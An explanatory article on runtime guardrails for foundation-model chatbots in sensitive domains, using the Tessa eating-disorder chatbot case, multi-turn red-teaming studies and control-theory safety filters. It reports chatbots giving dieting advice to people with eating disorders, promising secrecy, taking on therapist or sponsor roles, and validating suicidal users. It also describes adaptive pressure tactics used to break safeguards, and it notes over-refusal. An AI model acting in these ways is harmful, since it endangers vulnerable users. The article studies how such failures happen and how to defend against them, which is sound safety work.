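# Runtime guardrails for foundation models in health, legal and social services

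## What a runtime guardrail is and where it sits

A runtime guardrail checks an AI system's replies and actions while people are using the system, and blocks, changes or redirects any that would break a rule. Most of these systems run on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and many organisations then use for different purposes. In health, legal and social services, it is nearly always a language model holding a conversation. The guardrail is separate from the model's training, so whoever runs the service can add, edit or remove it without changing the model.

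*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) covers education, mental health care, caregiving and similar work. Legal information and public services share the features that make these domains difficult. Whether an answer is good depends on social or professional norms, and there is no answer key to check it against. The person asking may be ill, very young or frightened. Mistakes tend to accumulate over a conversation and are hard to undo. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a system that offers calming techniques in a clinic waiting room, where generic advice at the wrong moment can make the distress worse.

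### The Tessa case

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, ran a helpline for more than twenty years. The helpline received about 70,000 contacts in its last full year, according to *Eating disorder helpline takes down chatbot after it gave weight loss advice* (Wells, 2023), a load NEDA called unsustainable. In March 2023, NEDA told its volunteers that it would close the helpline and rely more on Tessa, a chatbot that had been on its website since February 2022.

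In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the field who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. According to her account in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa first mentioned "healthy eating habits", and when she asked for more detail, it gave her a diet plan: lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell also said that Tessa advised measuring her body composition with calipers, and that the advice came after she had disclosed her eating disorder, as Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* reported. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got the same deficit figure in her own test, along with a suggestion to see a dietitian, according to a WIRED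 report reprinted by the Houston Herald. This advice would be ordinary in a general dieting app, but for Tessa's users, a focus on losing weight worsens the illness.

A NEDA vice-president had assured Gizmodo that the chatbot, Tessa, "can't go off script". NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent in her screenshots.

That had once been roughly true. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead the design of the chatbot, told Michigan Public that her team had written every response in advance because AI was not ready for this population. In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), a randomised trial of the scripted version, 700 women at high risk either used the chatbot or went on a waiting list. The chatbot group showed a small reduction in concern about weight and shape, and after six months its odds of staying free of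 a clinical eating disorder were about twice those of the waiting list. In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added what it called an enhanced question and answer feature, which used generative AI to compose new replies, so the trial had tested a different product from the one Maxwell used. Cass's founder says that NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive says that nobody told NEDA and that it would have refused.

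Some of the chatbot's problems predated the generative upgrade. Its developers reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and described the scripted version's problems in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022). When one prompt asked for a small healthy eating goal, a user typed "Don't eat", and the stock reply congratulated her on doing this hard work. Another user, asked what made her feel good about herself, wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends. The chatbot replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" In October 2022 a second eating-disorder charity complained to NEDA about replies that sorted snacks into healthy and unhealthy. Cass attributes that wording to the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it.

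So Tessa failed both by sending replies that its designers never wrote and by sending replies that somebody had written for a different user answer. In both cases, nothing between the draft and the user checked whether the reply suited that person.

### Places to intervene

A developer can try to stop such replies at several points, and the safeguards at each point differ in coverage and reliability.

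Developers first shape a model's behaviour through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate replies and the developer tunes the model towards the ones they prefer. In Constitutional AI, the model critiques its own drafts against a written list of principles, and the developer trains it on the results. Training changes the model's average behaviour wherever it is used, but it can't guarantee how the model will behave in a particular conversation, because the training examples cover very little of an effectively unlimited range of conversations. Developers who apply this training more aggressively tend to get a model that refuses harmless requests.

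The system prompt, the standing instructions that a service places before every conversation, is the easiest option to implement. A service can use it to instruct the model never to give calorie targets. However, nothing forces the model to comply, small changes in wording can alter its behaviour, and instructions that work on the first turn may stop working later in a long conversation.

Decoding is the step at which the system picks each next token (a word or part of a word). Constrained decoding removes every token that would break a formal pattern, which guarantees that the output is valid in a required data format. It doesn't check the content, so a correctly formatted reply can still recommend a crash diet. Other decoding methods make a wanted tone more likely but sometimes distort the meaning.

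Input and output classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are separate models that sort messages into categories like self-harm or hate speech and then block or flag them. They are easy to update and don't need access to the main model's internals. However, they are limited by the categories and labelled examples their makers chose, and any threshold involves a trade-off between missed harms and false alarms. Such categories are also poorly suited to advice that is harmless to most people but dangerous to a few.

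Application-level dialogue rules set which topics a particular service handles, what order the steps in a conversation must follow, and which checks a reply must pass. Toolkits such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails let developers write these rules in a form that others can inspect. The rules mostly apply to a single message or reply, and each is only as reliable as the component that determines when to use it, which is often another fallible model.

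Some systems also take actions, such as filing a form or writing to a database, and a guardrail can check each action before it runs. GuardAgent, for example, turns written safety requirements into code that inspects planned actions. Ramnauth and colleagues rate these checks as stronger and easier to interpret than text moderation because actions have a definite form that code can test. However, somebody has to write an exact specification by hand, and the check offers no protection in cases the specification leaves out.

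Training is not a runtime guardrail, and a prompt hardly counts as one because it doesn't check anything. Most services combine several of these layers.

*Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) compared some of the layers on the kind of request that Tessa handled badly. A language model wrote 50 unsafe prompts, which sought dieting advice openly or in disguise, and 50 safe ones. The small, two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 answered them under different arrangements of these layers.

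| Arrangement | Unsafe prompts blocked, of 50 | Time, relative to no safeguard | Tokens, relative to no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strict system prompt | 11 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Keyword filter on the input | 26 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language model judging the input | 50 (47 in the paper's text) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Language model judging the draft reply | 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| One call that writes the reply and then a verdict on it | 50 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

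The weak results for the prompt and the keyword filter are believable, because keyword lists miss euphemisms and odd spellings, and a model may not follow a prompt. The perfect scores deserve much less trust. Reddy and Reddy planned to count the safe prompts each arrangement wrongly flagged but don't report the counts, and a filter that refused everything would also score 50 out of 50. Even for prompts exactly like these, no misses in fifty is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The same small model wrote and judged the drafts, so, as Reddy and Reddy acknowledge, it could miss the same problems in both roles. They also treat Tessa as a purely scripted system, which Cass's own account contradicts. Their abstract concludes that explicit checks at the last step are "sufficient" to prevent another Tessa, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that, on this sort of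 request, a check on the draft catches what a keyword list lets through.

### The vocabulary, in one conversation

In an invented exchange on an eating-disorder support service, a woman asks a model for ideas for regular meals. A few turns later she mentions that she had treatment for anorexia two years ago. Then she asks how many calories a day she could safely cut, and the model drafts a friendly paragraph that gives a number.

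The state is everything about the interaction so far that bears on what may happen next, and here it includes her disclosure. The action is the reply, if the service sends it. The trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, starting with the meal ideas. A check that covers only the last question and the draft reply will miss the problem, because both look ordinary without the rest of the state.

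The service's rules define a safe set of acceptable states, and an action is admissible if it keeps the conversation within that set. A monitor reports that a rule has been broken or soon will be, but does not intervene. A safety filter, which roboticists also call a shield, checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is not admissible. The replacement may be a fallback, a simpler behaviour that people approved in advance. Here, it might be a short message saying that the service does not give calorie figures and offering a link to a clinician. If the woman had written that she wanted to die, the right response would have been escalation, which means moving from ordinary conversation to a crisis protocol or a human being.

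A guardrail can use an LLM judge to check whether a draft reply breaks a rule. The judge is a language model that receives the rule and the reply and classifies the reply as compliant or not. Alternatively, a guardrail can use a fact extractor, which turns the conversation into named facts, such as whether the user has disclosed an eating disorder and whether the reply contains a numeric target. Ordinary program code then applies the rule to those facts. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a filter of this second kind for mental-health chatbots. It uses sixteen facts, fifteen of which come from a language model. The last, whether the reply contains the US crisis and emergency numbers 988 and 911, comes from an exact text match. When the extractor cannot determine a fact, the system fills in the more cautious value, a policy engineers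 call fail-closed. If the rules reject the reply, the system replaces it with a fallback message.

Any such detector can be judged by its sensitivity, the share of risky cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of safe cases it leaves alone. Both can vary widely within a single tool. The questionnaire that Tessa's developers used to screen people for existing eating disorders had a sensitivity of 0.90 for anorexia nervosa but only 0.55 for purging disorder, so it missed nearly half of the people with purging disorder. Its specificity ranged from 0.99 for anorexia to 0.78 for a mild form of binge eating.

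Low specificity also harms users. Tessa had a crisis module that responded to trigger words. When one user wrote that she was "only hurting myself with these conversations", meaning negative talk about her body, the module asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, but the exchange looped for ten more lines before she left for good. Chan and colleagues still kept the module on because it might one day catch a real crisis, which is a defensible choice of sensitivity over specificity.

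### Detecting, preventing, guaranteeing

A detector alone does not prevent bad replies. In 2019 and 2020, Tessa's developers read the chatbot's transcripts every month to find bad replies and rewrite the scripts. This human monitoring took little time, at most 60 hours of reading over six months. The developers reported that it worked, and they found only minor errors in the last 26,305 lines of user comments. But each bad reply they caught had already reached a user. Ramnauth and colleagues similarly argue that a classifier supplies a diagnostic signal, and that prevention also needs an intervention rule that blocks inadmissible actions before they happen.

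They also count most moderation of finished replies as too late, because the model has already produced the text. For a chatbot this seems too sweeping. Producing a draft harms nobody if the service holds it back until the check is done, as Reddy and Reddy's design does. If a service streams its replies word by word, the filter may stop the stream at the first bad sign, but the user has already read everything before that point. Whether an output check prevents harm or only detects it therefore depends on when the text reaches the user.

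Nearly all the layers above make failures less frequent, and their makers support them with test results. A guardrail can also guarantee that a specific failure cannot occur, provided certain assumptions hold. For example, Reddy and Reddy's keyword list includes a pattern that matches two to four digits followed by "cal", "kcal" or "calories". If the system scans every reply for that pattern before delivery and the code runs correctly, no matching reply will reach a user, whatever the model drafts, even in conversations unlike any that the developers tested. This guarantee is very narrow because it covers only a string of characters, so advice to skip lunch would pass the scan.

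The scripted Tessa also had a guarantee of this kind. It could send only replies from its authors' list, and in that sense Fitzsimmons-Craft was right to say that it "couldn't go off the rails". The guarantee depended on the list remaining the only source of replies, and Cass's upgrade changed that. Even while the guarantee held, it did not prevent Tessa from congratulating a woman for not eating, because the congratulation was on the list. The harm came from sending that line in response to what she had typed.

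Ramnauth and colleagues observe that recent work aiming at stronger guarantees gets them by fixing assumptions in advance, such as a known type of attacker or a restricted set of actions. This is harder to do for social norms. To enforce "do not encourage food restriction", a system first has to recognise encouragement, and today it uses a learned model to do so. The filter can be guaranteed to stop every reply the model flags, but the service can only estimate how often the model misses one.

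## How failures build up over a conversation

OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about users in crisis, that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges than in long ones. In the company's example, ChatGPT gives a hotline number when a user first brings up suicide, but much later in the same conversation it writes something the safeguards should have prevented, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. The post gave no figures, but a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

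A long conversation can go wrong in several ways, and they call for different guardrails. The model may become more likely to make mistakes as the conversation goes on, or it may be no more likely to make them but have more chances to. In both cases, an accurate check on every reply would catch the bad one. But sometimes the replies cause harm together even though each one passes the check, and then the guardrail needs to keep track of earlier turns. Three research teams ran multi-turn tests in 2026, all with language models playing the users, and their results provide more evidence about some of these possibilities than others.

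### Gradual and adaptive pressure

In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-5.2 write profiles of 50 imaginary patients. Each profile contained a life situation, a psychological weak point, a plan for up to 20 turns (a turn is one user message and the reply to it) and a description of what would count as a breach. GPT-5.2 then played each patient in conversations with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, and judged every reply. A conversation ended at the first breach.

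In the gradual version, the patient followed the plan whatever the chatbot replied. In the adaptive version, GPT-5.2 checked each reply for signs that the chatbot was softening, then chose where the patient should push next. One patient was a recently sober father who distrusted the health system and wanted a private sponsor. In the adaptive version, Gemini agreed to be his "consistent partner" in nightly check-ins and promised him confidentiality.

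Gradual pressure produced a breach in 87.3% of conversations, and adaptive pressure did so in 88%. The breach came at turn 9.21 on average under gradual pressure and at turn 4.64 under adaptive pressure. For all three models, it came 3.5 to 5.5 turns earlier under adaptive pressure.

The nine-turn average is weak evidence that models' safeguards become less reliable as a conversation goes on, because the opening turns of the gradual plans are deliberately about everyday matters. In one profile, the first six turns cover café shifts, tips and roommate trouble. A chatbot is unlikely to breach a limit before the user approaches it, and breaches came sooner when the patient approached the limit sooner. The user's requests seem to have mattered more than the length of the conversation.

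About half of the breaches were promises of certainty, such as telling an anxious person that they will definitely be fine. Cheng and colleagues explain that in panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder, reassurance brings brief relief but makes uncertainty harder to bear, so the person comes back for more. The study examined slow drift, but a check on single replies could catch its most common failure, because each promise is visible in the reply that contains it.

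### First replies against whole conversations

*When Support Crosses the Line* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn scores on its own benchmark, MindEth-Bench, which has 1,058 scenarios in Chinese based on 106 duties in Chinese mental-health law and professional codes. Nine models answered each opening request, and that first reply gave the single-turn score. A simulated user then kept pressing for up to 15 turns in total, using ten tactics such as claiming urgency, offering secrecy or recasting the request as fiction.

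The program chose its tactics using Monte Carlo tree search. Before each new turn, it simulated up to 20 exchanges with the model under test, and a judge scored the results. If a simulation produced a violation, the program used the first tactic from that simulation in the real conversation. Otherwise it picked a tactic at random, favouring those the search had explored most.

| Model | Violation in the first reply | Violation within 15 turns | Later violation, where the first reply was clean |
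|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 31.0% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.6% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.5% | 55.8% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.1% | 65.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6% | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| SoulChat | 28.2% | 77.6% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1% | 81.4% | 72.6% |
| ChatCounselor | 66.7% | 94.1% | 82.4% |

A single-turn test would have missed about three-quarters of the scenarios in which GPT-5.5 eventually failed. SoulChat and ChatCounselor, the two models tuned for mental-health support, did worse than most of the general-purpose models.

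The first reply is a poor guide to the conversation, but that doesn't mean the models got worse as they went. If GPT-5.5 had failed at its first-turn rate on each of 15 turns, 69% of the scenarios would have ended in a violation, but only 31% did. Its violations after the first turn also came early, at turn 5.4 on average. These results partly reflect selection, because the hardest scenarios fail at once and leave the easier ones running, so they can't rule out that the model got worse as conversations went on. Still, more chances to fail would explain most of the pattern. The open-weight models most often went straight from refusal or partial refusal to full compliance, though gradual slides were also frequent. Wang and colleagues state that their results do not show that length causes the decline.

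The search inflates the later figures as well. With random tactics, 13% of Qwen3-32B's conversations with a clean first reply went wrong later, compared with 44% with the search. Real users can't try out 20 exchanges before they type, so the lower figure is probably closer to ordinary use. Even that figure may be too high, because the simulated users kept pushing throughout the conversation.

### When each reply looks acceptable

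In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) looked for harm that arises from a sequence of messages. They first gave three small open-source mental-health chatbots 50 direct crisis prompts, and 92%, 88% and 85% of the replies offered appropriate crisis resources. They then had six simulated patients talk to each chatbot, again using a tree search to choose the patient's moves. All three chatbots failed when the patient disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns.

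In one transcript, a user says at turn five that everyone would be better off without them. The chatbot answers that feelings of being a burden are painful and understandable. By turn twelve, the user sees no point in continuing, and the chatbot calls the user's exhaustion valid. Chandra and colleagues call this the Empathy-Validation Trap. They describe each reply as appropriate on its own but the overall trajectory as harmful.

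The turn-five reply seems inappropriate even in isolation, because somebody who says that others would be better off without them should be asked about suicide. The comparison also changes both the wording, from direct to indirect, and the number of turns, from one to many. Without testing the indirect sentences as single prompts, nobody can tell how much of the failure comes from the length of the conversation and how much from a failure to recognize indirect wording.

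The simulation's rules lower the patient's distress after an empathic reply, so the patient's growing hopelessness probably came from the search, which could pick moves such as escalating distress. The transcripts therefore show chatbots failing to respond to a decline, but they can't show that sympathy caused it.

The team reported 67 distinct failure paths, including 19 of repeated validation and 15 of missed crisis. An automatic detector with a macro-F1 of 0.71 identified them. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (sensitivity), and macro-F1 averages it over the six failure categories. At the detector's measured precision in each category, about 18 of the 67 would be false alarms, and it would have missed other failures. The search also rewarded anything that triggered the detector, which could raise the share of false alarms. Three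 practitioners reviewed 12 of the transcripts and agreed on whether there was cause for concern in 10 of them. But the detector had flagged all 12, so the review didn't test how it handles good conversations.

### Kinds of drift

The transcripts are more useful for sorting failures into types than for counting them. For a guardrail, the important difference between types is how much of the conversation it must retain to detect each one.

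A chatbot can change role during a conversation, moving from giving information to acting as a therapist, sponsor or caseworker. Such changes made up about a fifth of the violations that Cheng and colleagues recorded. The chatbot often accepts the role in a single reply, and a check on that reply could stop the change. But a user can also build up the role through small requests, such as reminders and nightly check-ins, so the guardrail's state should include what the chatbot has already agreed to do.

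**Repeated validation without challenge.** Checking each reply on its own fails to catch this problem, because the fifth sympathetic reply may read just like the first. Chandra and colleagues suggest that after a set number of validating replies in a row, the system should require one that offers a coping step or another way of seeing the problem. Counting the replies is easy to program, but recognising validation requires a model, and they don't specify what the number should be.

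**Growing dependence.** The chatbot presents itself as always available, or as the user's main support, and the user comes to treat it that way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened attachment. Much of the evidence is in how often someone returns and whom they have stopped seeing, so a guardrail that keeps no information between chats will miss it.

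**Missed accumulation of weak signals.** Messages that are not alarming individually can be alarming together, as in the invented exchange about cutting calories. Chandra and colleagues recommend a risk score that adds up across turns and sessions. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a similar system. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can consult them in later chats when a serious safety concern arises. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because ChatGPT could keep consulting a mistaken note about suicidal intent in later chats until the note expires.

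### What simulated users and automatic judges leave unproved

The three teams' simulated users applied more pressure as the conversation went on, so the results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure. To test length alone, researchers would need to send the same risky message after zero, ten and fifty neutral turns, which none of the teams did. Because no real people took part as users, the results also don't show how often models fail in ordinary use or whether anyone gets worse.

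False alarms from automatic judges also accumulate over long conversations. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of good replies would flag at least one reply in 26% of flawless 15-turn conversations, if its errors were independent. False alarms would accumulate in the same way for a runtime guardrail that checks every reply.

Wang and colleagues did the most to check their judge. Two experts labelled 100 conversations, agreed on 92%, and settled the rest by discussion. By their labels, 90.6% of the judge's flags were correct, and it found 89.2% of the violations. Cheng and colleagues reviewed the logs from 20 profiles by hand to confirm that the recorded breaches met the criteria, which GPT-5.2 had written. Their review provided little evidence about the breaches GPT-5.2 missed.

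Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Whether newer models drift less

On MindEth-Bench, newer models fail less often later in a conversation, at least among one company's models. GPT-5.5 failed later in 25% of the conversations it had started well, compared with 45% for the older GPT-4.1. The chatbots in the other two studies are old or small by late 2026 standards, so their failure rates shouldn't be taken as typical of current systems.

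OpenAI's own figures are harder to interpret. In October 2025 the company estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in challenging long conversations. In May 2026 it reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% where the topic was suicide or self-harm, and by 16% where the danger was to other people. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

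Test designs have also varied. In its report on GPT-5.1, OpenAI described its offline tests as typically very long conversations that already contained bad replies from past models. These tests measure whether a model recovers from another model's drift. OpenAI's newer "dynamic" tests come closer to measuring how a model's own failures build up, because a simulated user reacts to the model's replies.

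Progress on those tests has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in May, shows the self-harm score rising from 0.842 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.976 for GPT-5.2 Instant, then falling to 0.924 and 0.913 for the next two models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on the August update, gives scores of 0.967 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant and 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that replaced it. OpenAI calls that drop statistically significant, but it saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on live traffic, and it says it will investigate the mismatch. Scores from the two reports can't be combined into one series because GPT-5.3 Instant scores 0.924 in the first and 0.816 in the second.

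These scores also give the share of individual messages that comply with policy, a unit that OpenAI's own warning called into question, not the share of conversations that stay safe throughout. With a score of 0.901 and ten replies in every conversation, about 10% of conversations would contain a violation if the bad replies were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, and about 65% would if they were spread at random.

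OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on self-harm and violence in conversations where typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims significant gains on all of these tests. The company also ran the same prompts with a safeguard that gathers warning signs from separate conversations, so that detecting them no longer depends on the model alone.

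## Methods taken from robotics and control theory

Whether a robot's next movement is safe depends on where the robot is and how fast it is going. Control engineers have therefore worked for decades on keeping a whole sequence of actions within limits when each action may look harmless, and chatbots raise the same problem in long conversations. The engineers have proofs that their methods work, but the proofs are about machines and apply to a conversation only where it has the properties the proofs rely on.

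### The formal model

Ramnauth and colleagues describe a deployed model with an equation from control theory:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), ξ(t))

The number t counts the turns, s(t) is the state and a(t) is the action. The disturbance ξ(t) covers whatever the system doesn't control, such as what the user types next or what an outside database returns. The function f, called the dynamics, gives the next state from the current state, action and disturbance. In the invented exchange about cutting calories, s(t) includes the woman's treatment for anorexia, a(t) is the paragraph with a calorie figure, and ξ(t) is what she does with that paragraph and what she writes back.

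A system has forward invariance if, whenever it starts in the safe set, it stays there at every later turn. A guardrail can ensure this by permitting only admissible actions at each turn, meaning those that keep the next state in the safe set under every disturbance that could occur. The conversation starts in a safe state and every permitted action leads to another safe state, so the system never reaches an unsafe one.

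Under this definition, a reply that leads to a safe state 99.9% of the time is inadmissible, because some possible disturbance still leads to an unsafe state. Some states may have no admissible action. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest that the system then write a new reply or delay answering. But saying nothing is also an action, so if the admissible set is empty, saying nothing is inadmissible too.

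### Barrier functions and safety filters

A barrier function, h, gives every state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays in a safe set exactly when h is not falling at any point on the edge. This condition applies only once the system is at the edge, so it gives a controller no warning. Some later versions required that h never fall anywhere, which would stop the robot from approaching the wall at all. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada introduced control barrier functions in 2014. In the form that is now standard, h may fall, but the maximum permitted rate shrinks to zero as h does. For a machine that moves continuously, the rate of change of h must be at least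 −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

A chatbot acts in turns, so a version for step-by-step systems suits it better. Agrawal and Sreenath developed one in a 2017 paper on two-legged robots, which the survey *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites. The condition is

h(t+1) ≥ (1 − γ) h(t)

where γ is a fixed number above 0 and no greater than 1. Suppose a robot is 1.0 m from a wall and γ is 0.3, so that each step may use up at most 30% of the remaining distance. After one step the robot must be at least 0.70 m away, after two at least 0.49 m, and after three at least 0.343 m. The permitted distance keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, because 70% of a positive number is still positive.

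A safety filter can apply this rule to a controller that has no information about walls. If the controller proposes a first step of 0.10 m, the filter allows it. If the controller proposes 0.50 m, the filter substitutes 0.30 m, the closest step the rule permits. Ames and colleagues set this up as an optimisation problem, in which the filter finds the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

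So far the robot has had a perfect sensor. Now suppose the sensor always reads too high, by up to 5 cm. At 1.0 m it reads 1.05 m, so the filter permits a step of 0.315 m and the robot ends up 0.685 m away. The next two distances are 0.465 m and 0.310 m. Even this small error makes the robot hit the wall on the ninth step.

To fix this, the filter can subtract the sensor's largest possible error from every reading and let the robot move up to 30% of what is left in each step. The corrected reading is never more than the true distance, so the true distance never falls by more than 30% in a step. The correction makes the robot less useful, because it can no longer come closer than 5 cm when the reading is accurate, or 10 cm when the reading is 5 cm too low. If the sensor's largest error doubles, the filter must subtract twice as much.

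Errors in movement need a larger margin relative to their size. If the wheels can slip forward by up to 3 cm on every step, the margin for slipping is 3 cm divided by γ, or 10 cm. With that margin, a robot about to touch the wall backs away by 3 cm per step, just enough to cancel the largest possible slip. With both kinds of error, the filter needs a margin of 15 cm.

These margins can be set only because both errors have a limit. A sensor might be accurate to a centimetre on 99 readings out of 100 but occasionally report 10 m when the wall is 10 cm away. The filter would then permit a step of almost 3 m, and a margin large enough to prevent a crash would stop the robot from working.

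### States from which failure is unavoidable

The robot in the example can choose the length of every step freely, but a car needs room to brake. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against touching the wall, but no action can prevent the crash.

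A car at distance d from a wall, with speed v and maximum braking b, can stop in time only if v² is at most 2bd. For example, if b is 8 m/s², a car 4 m from the wall can stop only if its speed is at most 8 m/s. The barrier function therefore has to include speed as well as distance, for example h = 2bd − v². The largest set of states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever is called the viability kernel. The safe set must lie within this kernel, because no controller can avoid failure forever from a state outside it.

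Reachability analysis finds these sets by working out which states can lead to which others. The calculation grows so quickly with the number of variables that it is impractical for complex machines. A method that needs less computation simulates one planned escape from the current state, such as full braking. If the simulated car stops before the wall, the current state is safe. If it doesn't, the method treats the state as unsafe, even though a better escape might exist. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the forecast can become less accurate as the escape gets longer.

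Ramnauth and colleagues propose a similar check as a possible extension of Grounded Observer, their filter for chatbot replies. In their example, a user writes, "I don't think anyone would care if I disappeared", and the model drafts a sympathetic reply that suggests getting some rest and revisiting things tomorrow. A second model simulates what the user might write next. If the simulated user often goes on to express an immediate intention to die, the guardrail rejects the draft and starts a crisis protocol, even though the draft's wording breaks no rule.

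### An untrusted controller with a trusted backup

In May 2016, a student pilot blacked out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Then an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

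Hobbs and colleagues use this rescue to introduce runtime assurance. It pairs a main controller that nobody has fully verified, such as a human pilot or a neural network, with a simple backup that engineers have verified. A switching rule determines which one controls the system. One common rule allows a proposed action only if the backup could still keep the system safe from the state that the action would produce. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once.

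The backup must also bring the system to a state it can stay in. A car can park, an aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. Engineers then need to verify only the backup and the switch, and they don't have to repeat that work when the main controller changes.

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a smoother version on a modified F-16. Their filter mixes the pilot's command with the backup's command, a level 180-degree turn. The pilot has almost full control far from a limit, and the backup's share rises to 100% at the limit. In 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force.

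Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, and the jet stayed within its altitude and airspace limits in the results they present. However, the g-force measured on board slightly exceeded the 4 g limit, even though the filter never commanded more than 4 g. Their model treated the aircraft's response as a simple lag, but the real response was more complicated. They say a larger margin, or a better model with a limit on the g-force itself, could remove the problem. They also acknowledge that their safety assurances are "predicated on the choice of model".

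### What the proofs need, and what a conversation offers

| Method | What it guarantees | What the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function with a safety filter | The system never leaves the safe set | A model that predicts the next state, a reading of the current state, a limit on every error, and a permitted action in every safe state |
| Reachability analysis | The system never enters a state from which failure is unavoidable | A complete model, and limits on what the surroundings can do |
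| Simulated escape | The backup still works from the current state | An accurate forecast of the backup, and a condition the system can stay in |
| Runtime assurance | The system stays safe whatever the main controller proposes | A switch that acts early enough, and a backup that works whenever the switch triggers |

Aircraft engineers can derive the dynamics, f, from the laws of motion, and even then a simplification let the g-force exceed its limit. No one can write a comparable equation for how a frightened person will respond to a sentence. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that designers know neither f nor the safe set precisely in practice. A cautious designer might choose a smaller set meant to lie well inside the true one, but this is hard to confirm when the true set's boundary is unknown.

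A simulated user can stand in for f, but any guarantee then applies only to the simulated user. Chandra and colleagues' simulation has a rule that empathic replies lower distress, so a lookahead filter built on it would probably approve the long runs of validating replies that the researchers warn against.

**Bounded disturbances.** Engineers can often measure a sensor's largest error and add a safety margin to cover it. A fact extractor either detects that a user has disclosed an eating disorder or misses it, so its errors are more like a sensor's occasional wildly wrong readings. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys language models that supervise engineered systems such as power grids and robots, and treats the models' errors as disturbances. It assumes only that large errors are improbable, which supports at most a probabilistic guarantee. An extractor's misses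 also accumulate over a conversation, as false alarms do. If the chance of a miss is 1% on each turn, independently, the chance of at least one miss over 20 turns is 18%.

These methods need a measurable state. The robot can measure its distance from the wall, with some error. A chatbot has the user's words, but it can't observe what she is leaving out or whether she has eaten today. The closest equivalent to a safety margin here is a fail-closed rule, but it works only if the extractor reports its uncertainty, and it adds no caution when the extractor is confident and wrong.

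**An available safe action.** Many guardrails make a chatbot refuse when they detect a problem. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusing isn't always safe. An AI driver that refuses to steer as it approaches an obstacle at high speed can cause a crash. Someone who discloses a suicide plan and receives only a refusal is also left in danger. A service therefore needs a better fallback, such as a message that clinicians wrote in advance or a human on duty. Even an approved fallback can do harm in the wrong context, as Tessa's crisis questions did.

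### Defining a safe set that the service can stay in

If a service defined a state as safe when the user is not in crisis, a filter using that definition would reject every reply, including the crisis message, and would reject silence too. A user may disclose a crisis at any moment, even after a perfect reply, so no action can guarantee that the conversation stays in the safe set, and no action is admissible in any state. Better classifiers wouldn't help, because the problem is in the definition.

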